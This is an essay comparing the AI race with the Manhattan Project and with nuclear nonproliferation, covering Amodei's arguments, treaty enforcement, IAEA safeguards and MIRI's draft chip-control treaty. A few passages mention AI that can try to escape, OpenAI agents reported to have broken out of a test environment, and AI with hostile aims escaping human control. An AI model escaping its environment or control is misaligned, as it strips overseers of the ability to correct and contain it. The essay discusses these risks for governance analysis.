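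Einstein's letter asked only for a trusted go-between for the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and money for university laboratories. Roosevelt did not receive it until mid-October, and by the spring of 1940 his uranium committee had allotted just $6,000, according to Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*. The Manhattan Project, the crash programme, began in 1942, after refugee physicists in Britain had calculated that a few kilograms of uranium could wreck the centre of a city.

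Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project, stated the argument for racing most clearly. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls thinking of the bomb in February 1939 and trying to forget it, because he did not believe scientists should make such weapons. The German conquest of Poland changed his mind. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, the only way to keep him from using it was to have one too and threaten to retaliate.

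This argument holds whenever the enemy might be trying to build the technology first and his success would be intolerable, even if he turns out to be behind or not trying at all. An unnecessary bomb project would waste money and labour (about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944), whereas a German monopoly on the bomb could have decided the war.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

The most developed version of this argument for AI is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who later that year called for AI development to slow. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. This is the country of geniuses that MIRI pictures as a hostile foreign power. Amodei thinks a competent official reporting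 on it to a head of state would probably call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

That phrase covers much more than China. Amodei lists five dangers. The first is that the geniuses have hostile aims of their own, and here he mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as countries that people once feared would take over the world. On this danger, he and MIRI use the war in the same way. The argument for racing begins with another danger on his list, that an existing government owns the geniuses and uses them to seize power.

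Amodei observes that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Using AI instead would remove even the chance of refusal. The events of 1989 show that the effect of refusal can vary greatly. In Leipzig that October, the East German security forces let some 70,000 demonstrators march past them, and the regime collapsed within weeks. In Beijing that May, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but other commanders carried out the crackdown in June and the government survived.

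He worries about four tools in particular:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and also follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance by AI could make sense of all the world's electronic communications and produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
- **Propaganda.** An AI agent that had known someone for years could shape most of that person's opinions.
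- An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise a ruler on how to use the other three.

Amodei thinks a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect such a country. A rival might use AI to find its submarines or disable its warning satellites. If the rival took over through surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment to retaliate. Even a balance of power worries him, because several states could each oppress their own people permanently, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

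Amodei's first remedy is to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He compares such sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison fits the motive of putting a commercial win ahead of security, but it fits the goods less well, because a warhead is a finished weapon and a chip is an ingredient with many harmless uses. Exporting centrifuges would be a closer match. His case for the ban depends mainly on timing, since he believes that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the next few years matter most.

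Amodei doesn't trust democracies with these tools either. He ranks them second among the threats, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He thinks they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

An early test of those limits came in 2026. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks, recounts how Anthropic lost its contract with the Department of Defense over its concerns about surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Courts have called that step unlawful, so a democracy's safeguards worked in this case, although its own government had pushed against them.

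### The Manhattan Project comes to Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year, China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and a defence contractor and a think tank compared the contest to the space race.

The atomic bomb later became the favoured comparison. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as good as humans at every mental task, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department, which grew out of the original project,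 wrote that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

The main federal programme to carry the label so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The order, published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), says that America is in a race for global technology dominance and needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The programme's aims are milder than this language suggests. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that officials also compared it to the Apollo programme and that it aims to double the productivity and impact of research. That is a worthy goal, but a country would not lose a war by reaching it second. The commission's proposal is much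 closer to the Manhattan Project because it names a single goal that a rival might reach first.

Whether such a prize exists is disputed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) objects that AI is not "a discrete project with a clear endpoint" and that the country that gains most from it may not be the one that builds the best model first. On this view, the Manhattan Project is the wrong model even for someone who wants America to win. Amodei would answer that self-improving AI does create something like a finish line, because the leader might gain a permanent lead. The case for a sprint therefore depends heavily on that forecast. Without it, AI looks more like electricity, where most countries lost little by not being first.

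The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) agrees that America should compete but draws a different lesson from the bomb, that a country should gather talent and fund research steadily. Einstein, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Rotblat were all immigrants or visitors, and most had fled fascism, so a government that applied this lesson would start with its visa rules.

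### What the Americans knew about the German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on America in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence from Germany and was assuming that German physicists knew what he knew and had started earlier.

The Germans did know much of it but had drawn the opposite conclusion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that in the same month Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. After that, they ran a modest research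 programme on reactors.

The Allies found this out slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress, partly because its agents could track Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, too easily. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept that conclusion as final while reports that Germany had enough uranium remained unexplained. Yet by June the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense.

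The best evidence came from Alsos, a task force of soldiers and scientists that moved with the Allied armies, sometimes ahead of them, to find out how close Hitler was to a bomb. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, as saying that documents the team found in Strasbourg in November 1944 proved Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The first American test was still eight months away. Groves was not fully convinced until his men had seized the German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945.

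Rotblat was already uneasy. In *Rotblat Account*, he remembers a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave Los Alamos, where scientists designed the American one, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. No other scientist left the laboratory on these grounds, though historians have suggested that Rotblat had other reasons too.

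Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would come true. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people, who at least had a conscience about it, were a minority. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide. CERN Courier adds that it was common knowledge in the laboratory that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

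Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the builders' reasons and found them eerily similar to those AI developers give today. He also acknowledged that nuclear weapons may have made another world war less likely, a benefit few of the scientists were working toward in 1942.

The decision to start was reasonable. Even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which regards the race as a mistake, has described the scientists as "surely right" to press for the project given what they knew in 1942. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, but he could not have known. The project began as a deterrent to a German bomb, so the decision to continue after November 1944 needs a different defence, such as the war with Japan or the coming rivalry with Stalin. The bombs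 destroyed two cities in Japan, which had no nuclear weapons.

American experts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. But Americans also underestimated the Soviet Union. Stalin was already racing to build an atomic bomb in 1946, and Houghton notes in a dissertation on atomic intelligence that the first Soviet bomb came almost four years before American national security experts expected it.

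The American project helped cause that second surprise, because Soviet spies had stolen its secrets. A leader's progress can speed up its rival's, and this may be truer of AI, since a company that sells access to a model also lets competitors learn from its answers. American supporters of racing accuse the Chinese company DeepSeek of training its models on the output of Western ones.

These histories make a good case for spending heavily on intelligence about a rival's AI, and for deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to stop racing. Groves did not say what evidence would have been enough for him until he had the German scientists in custody. Detaining the rival's scientists is not an option with China.

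### Whether a treaty would bind a dictatorship

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a security think tank in Virginia, argue that China would not agree to limits on AI and keep to them, so America cannot rely on a treaty to avoid the race. They reason that a treaty would bind only the democracies, where courts and officials enforce it, because in a dictatorship the ruling party decides whether anyone obeys. They want the United States to deny China chips and know-how unilaterally and to move "as quickly as possible".

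Dodge and Hochberg's main historical evidence is the Treaty of Versailles, which in 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Germany broke these terms. They write that the Allies knew this but lacked the will to enforce the treaty, and were slow to arm even after Hitler made his aims plain.

All of this happened, but it does not fit the argument well. Much of the secret cheating took place before 1933, when Germany was a parliamentary democracy. Its army trained pilots and tank crews at hidden bases in the Soviet Union. Hitler kept some of his early rearmament secret, but in March 1935 he publicly announced conscription and an air force. One detail does support Dodge and Hochberg. In December 1926 a Social Democrat described the army's dealings with Moscow in the German parliament, which nobody could have done under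 Hitler, and the government fell.

The victors also imposed Versailles on the loser, whereas limits that countries negotiated with one another had a somewhat better record between the wars. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, Britain, America and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships. Japan kept roughly to its quota until 1934, when it gave the required notice, and it left two years later. Its rivals therefore had warning of the danger, although they used it poorly.

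The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example for Dodge and Hochberg than anything at Versailles. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stock. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and the West did not learn the scale of the programme until defectors described it around 1990. A single secret programme like this could be enough to make a ban on superintelligence fail.

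Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not do better with AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without changing anything an inspector could count. But their own policy assumes that chips are scarce and hard enough to replace for export controls to hold for five to ten years. If customs officers can track chips, treaty inspectors could count them. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that export controls, unlike inspections, don't need Beijing's cooperation. But they also admit that smugglers and cloud services already get around the controls, so both approaches would have gaps.

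### How the race looks from Beijing

The Soviet Union cheated on biological weapons partly because its leaders assumed America was cheating too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival's response can leave both worse off. An AI race could be a severe case, unlike the missile gap, which was mild.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to Amodei's essay, complains that he never discusses this. His proposals do raise the issue. He wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and to gain enough of a lead in AI to contain those autocracies. Officials in Beijing would probably not see these aims as defensive.

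AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes a paradox it calls the Manhattan Trap. The more decisive an advantage superintelligence would give, the more reason America has to race for it, and the more reason China has to treat the American project as a threat to its existence and to sabotage or attack it. Racing openly against a nuclear power with which America is at peace could therefore start a war. The Manhattan Project did not carry this risk, because America was already at war with Germany, which barely suspected the secret work at Los Alamos.

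Supporters of the race can reply that Nixon's restraint on germ weapons did nothing to reassure Moscow, and that America gains nothing by holding back if China will build superintelligence anyway. That argument depends on China's intentions, and critics faulted the commission's 2024 recommendation for offering so little evidence of them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves think that China is behind and wants limits so that it can catch up. If they are right, China has a selfish reason to sign an agreement on limits, and America has time to find out what terms it would accept.

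The same response to Amodei also argues that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries", and that other states should worry about whether a government is aggressive. History partly supports this. Communist Albania was among the most repressive states in Europe, yet it spent decades building bunkers against invasion, while Britain and France conquered much of the world as their parliaments grew more democratic. The lesson of 1939 comes from Nazi Germany, which was both totalitarian and bent on conquest.

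Amodei has two answers. He also fears for the Chinese people, who would suffer first and have no say, so his concern would remain even if China never invaded another country. And a government's present intentions offer little reassurance if it might soon be able to do whatever it liked. A third answer, which his critic doesn't address, is that Beijing claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. These are good reasons to fear a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, but weaker reasons to want an American one, because the US government's intentions can change too.

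Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), makes another objection to the comparison. Nuclear states work hard to control who has their weapons, whereas AI companies make money by distributing models as widely and quickly as they can. The winner of an AI race might therefore not gain a monopoly. As Dodge and Hochberg recount, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its own model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. AI is also harder to guard because, unlike a bomb, it can try to escape. Gibbons points to the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and concludes that the government needs time, which may mean delaying new models and strictly limiting AI that improves itself.

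The biggest difference between the race for the atomic bomb and the race for AI is that a bomb could not pursue aims of its own. If Szilard was wrong about Germany, the world got nuclear weapons some years early, which was bad, but America kept control of its own. If today's racers are wrong about China, they may have rushed to build an AI that escapes human control, as MIRI fears. AI Frontiers argues that a race would push governments to cut corners on safety and that military secrecy would shut out researchers who could help. Amodei takes the risk of AI with hostile aims seriously but doesn't regard it as inevitable or even probable. How likely people think that risk is largely determines whether they find the example of 1939 encouraging or alarming.

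### Tyranny without an end

A dictatorship that lasted forever would be an existential risk even if everybody survived. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation, because in all three humanity loses nearly everything it might have become.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked how such a regime could last. He saw two main reasons why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not. After a dictator died, his successors often lacked his zeal, as happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao. Freer, richer countries abroad also showed both rulers and subjects that life could be better. New technology might help leaders choose loyal successors, and a world government would leave no freer countries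 for comparison. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years. An AI that never aged or lost its commitment to the regime's ideology would deal with the succession problem more thoroughly than anything he considered.

Writers disagree about whether this would be worse than extinction. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be. In the 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that even worldwide communist rule would be a lesser evil than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because tyrannies, unlike extinction, eventually end. The philosopher Sidney Hook argued against him in print and rejected surrender even if survival required it. Russell's argument was strong because every tyranny until then had weakened or fallen. Amodei's four tools are dangerous because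 they might prevent a future tyranny from doing either.

How bad tyranny is compared with extinction affects whether racing makes sense. Suppose racing lowers the chance of permanent tyranny by *t* and raises the chance of extinction by *r*, and permanent tyranny is *k* times as bad as extinction. Racing is then worthwhile only if *kt* is greater than *r*. For example, using invented figures, if a race cut the risk of tyranny from 10 to 5 per cent but raised the risk of extinction from 10 to 20 per cent, tyranny would have to be more than twice as bad as extinction to justify racing. Someone who thinks safety work can keep *r* close to zero will want to race even if tyranny is much less bad than extinction.

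It is easy to overstate *t*, because the winner of the race might become the tyrant. AI Frontiers warns that one corrupt official, a coup or a sophisticated hack could turn an America with superintelligence into an autocracy "more absolute than any in history". The calculation should subtract the tyranny that racing creates from the tyranny it prevents.

People who would rather stop AI by treaty face a similar problem. Caplan feared that dread of other catastrophes would be used to justify a world government, which would make it easier for totalitarianism to last. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that surviving some future inventions might require both near-total surveillance and effective global governance, but recognised that these could serve a despot just as well. A body strong enough to stop a great power from building AI would need access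 to that power's data centres and, ultimately, the ability to use force.

The danger depends on what the inspectors have to watch. As long as building frontier AI takes enormous data centres, inspectors can leave private life alone. If better methods let a few hundred chips do the same work, they would have to search smaller sites, which could eventually include people's homes. A treaty body would still have two advantages over the winner of a race. It would be enforcing a ban on the AI that makes permanent tyranny plausible, and its strongest members would be rivals with good reason to watch one another. Both advantages would disappear if the members allowed the body to keep a superintelligence for its own use.

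## International control of nuclear technology as a model for AI treaties

People who would rather restrain AI by treaty than win a race for it usually look to the system that governments built after 1945 to keep nuclear weapons from spreading as a precedent. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American nuclear plants.

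The record on nuclear weapons looks good. In 1963, President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 states to have them within a decade, according to *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay that Minval Politika published in Russian. Nine states have them now, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Nuclear weapons are hard to acquire mainly because bomb material is hard to make, not because designs are secret. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs to design one from published sources, and the laboratory judged that they had succeeded. But they would still have needed plutonium to build it. A state needs reactors or enrichment plants to make bomb material, and these are expensive and hard to hide. Nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states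 or groups, therefore came to rely largely on monitoring this material.

For AI, the obvious candidate for control is the advanced chip. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is the most detailed attempt to build an agreement around chip controls. Scher and colleagues pair the draft's articles with precedents, many of them nuclear, but caution that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

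### Ownership before inspection

The first American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, went much further than inspection. Five consultants to the State Department finished it in March 1946. Their chair, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and Robert Oppenheimer taught the others the physics.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected a system in which each state would run its own atomic industry under international inspection. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owner intended. The report also expressed doubt that able scientists would want a career policing other people's work.

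The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and supply states with material for safe uses. Violations would be easy to detect, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated reason. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain little and would alert every other country.

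President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN that June. Baruch revised it to call for swift punishment of violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, of which it then had about nine, but only after the control system was running. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order for the Soviet Union, with states first banning and destroying the bombs and then discussing control. On 1 July, during the talks, the Americans tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini atoll. At the end of the year ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support, the plan was never put into effect.

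Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, wants governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology, but he finds the history of the Baruch Plan discouraging. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he writes that the plan died because it required the only power with the bomb to give up its advantage on a promise. This explanation is incomplete, because the plan's timetable would also have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while America still had bombs.

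Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites two fuller explanations of the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the proposal as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. A fairer offer might have failed too, since Stalin badly wanted his own bomb. But Boudreaux and colleagues draw a sensible lesson for AI, which is that a proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

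### The bargain that lasted

Governments later settled for much less. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN that states could have nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons, a plan that became known as Atoms for Peace. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and check that states kept their promises. At first it inspected only the plants and material that a government or its supplier had submitted for inspection. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear explosion in 1974. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions.

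The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly expanded what inspectors could check. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties. A member can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

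The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons and choose which of their civilian plants the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

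The NPT is therefore a good precedent for only part of what supporters of an AI treaty want. It is evidence that the two strongest powers can agree to restrain other countries, but a halt on superintelligence would have to restrain those two powers first, as the Baruch Plan tried to do.

### How inspectors count plutonium

Under the IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards, a government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the plant's records with their own measurements, and they install seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

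The agency measures its success against an amount of material and a time. The amount, which it calls a significant quantity, is roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the explosive isotope, uranium-235. The plutonium figure is higher than the about 6 kilograms in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki because the agency allows for losses in manufacture.

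How quickly the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect missing nuclear material depends on how much work remains before the material is usable in a bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn it into bomb parts in a few weeks or less. It allows three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, since the state would have to extract it first, and a year for the low-enriched uranium used in power stations.

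These are goals, and they are hard to meet at large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 per cent on that amount would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Besides weighing the material, inspectors at such a plant therefore need cameras, frequent samples and detailed knowledge of the pipework.

Iraq exposed a worse problem by hiding a bomb programme while it belonged to the NPT and kept passing its inspections. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered the secret programme, which employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter.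 Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used but the United States had then abandoned as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also started a crash effort to take enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb before anyone noticed.

The inspectors had correctly audited the records they were given, but those records left out the secret plants. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which governments declare far more about their nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants and swab surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. States can decline to sign the protocol, but most have accepted it.

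Better detection of violations does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In 1992 samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Chips in place of plutonium

In MIRI's draft, chips correspond to the scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon, training to enrichment, and a model's weights to the finished weapon. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model, and weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that anyone needs to run the model.

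| Nuclear technology | AI | What the draft agreement would do | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Put every cluster above 16 standard chips under inspection | Chips give off no radiation, and training does not use them up |
| Enrichment | Training runs | Ban the largest and monitor medium-sized ones | Better methods keep reducing the computation that training needs |
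| Finished bombs | Model weights | Ban heavy retraining of existing models | Anyone can copy weights at almost no cost |

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit.

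The counterpart to the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold is a cluster of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every larger cluster on their territory and bring it into a declared facility.

The choice of 16 chips reflects how much computation they can do. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves about half that rate, so 16 chips manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is too slow to attract most would-be violators.

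The draft by Scher and colleagues would also ban anyone from giving an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. But by the same arithmetic, sixteen chips would reach that limit in 73 days without any inspector watching. Since developers have published the weights of many powerful models, exploiting this gap may be the easiest way to cheat.

Large data centres pose the opposite problem because they work so quickly. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days. An agency that aimed to detect such a run within a month would be far too late. Scher and colleagues want constant monitoring, with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match.

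A proposal to limit the speed of connections between chips in data centres has a close nuclear parallel. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. A data centre with deliberately slow connections could still answer customers' questions but could not easily train a new model, much as low-enriched uranium can fuel a power station but not a bomb.

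Iraq showed that nuclear inspectors need to look for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think a secret site with 100,000 AI chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would therefore track chips starting at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processor chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, so inspectors could follow each new chip from production to its data centre. Their draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country.

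However, a surprise inspection would need the consent of the whole executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues took the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. They may have judged that neither power would sign without a veto. Each would still have its own satellites and spies, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. But the draft would let both countries protect themselves with a veto, which Baruch had insisted no great power should be able to do.

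China might also object on Gromyko's grounds. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead in AI as a drawback of their plan. But China might think the plan would make that lead permanent, because the draft bans research into better AI chips and requires unanimous consent for sales of the machines that make them. China currently depends on foreign suppliers for its best chips, so by signing it would be agreeing to stop catching up.

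The ban on research is meant to keep the thresholds meaningful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. The limits date from 2025, so they may already be about three times too high. Nuclear inspectors have not faced this problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed much less.

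Restricting research has some precedent. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even in private. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

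### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI, and selected 43 studies. She excluded work that compares the two without examining a nuclear case in depth, and proposals that only extend existing law to military AI.

Some studies concern the early years of a powerful technology. Ord, for example, looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers should not delay safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Others deal with strategy between rivals. Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and found that sharing complex devices required a high degree of trust, because explaining them could expose secrets.

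The third problem area is international institutions, where the IAEA is a popular model but is also often criticised. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where researchers borrow ideas from nuclear power, such as the rule that a developer must show in advance that a risk is below a set limit.

Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because scholars use it to borrow concepts, learn what to avoid, and make bold proposals respectable. As an example of the last use, Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of international control and applied it to AI. If anyone calls the idea unthinkable, they can at least reply that the US government once proposed it for nuclear technology.

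She is right about how scholars use the comparison, but her method could not show whether their lessons are correct. People who think nuclear history offers no lessons for AI rarely write studies of it, so the sample overrepresents people who think it does. And if nuclear policies count as lessons whether or not they fit AI, no evidence could show that the comparison is useless. A government choosing an inspection system needs to know, more narrowly, whether the features that made nuclear inspection work are present in AI.

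### Copying, companies and ordinary uses

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argue that AI lacks the main feature that nuclear controls depend on. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium met that condition. Horowitz and Kahn think chips meet it only temporarily, because smugglers already carry advanced Nvidia chips into China and Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own.

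AI chips are smuggled into China under controls aimed at China. If China joined a treaty, its police would help look for the chips. Nuclear technology also spread despite controls. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nuclear know-how could be copied too, but controls still slowed most buyers.

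Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about inspecting AI. Baker expects verification, or checking that parties keep to an agreement, to face similar difficulties in both fields. Inspectors have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, catch cheats who have money and skill, and count items with civilian uses across a whole country. According to Hatz, Baker concludes that verifying AI treaties could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Baker also warned that states would probably accept less intrusion for AI, because they gave its dangers a low priority.

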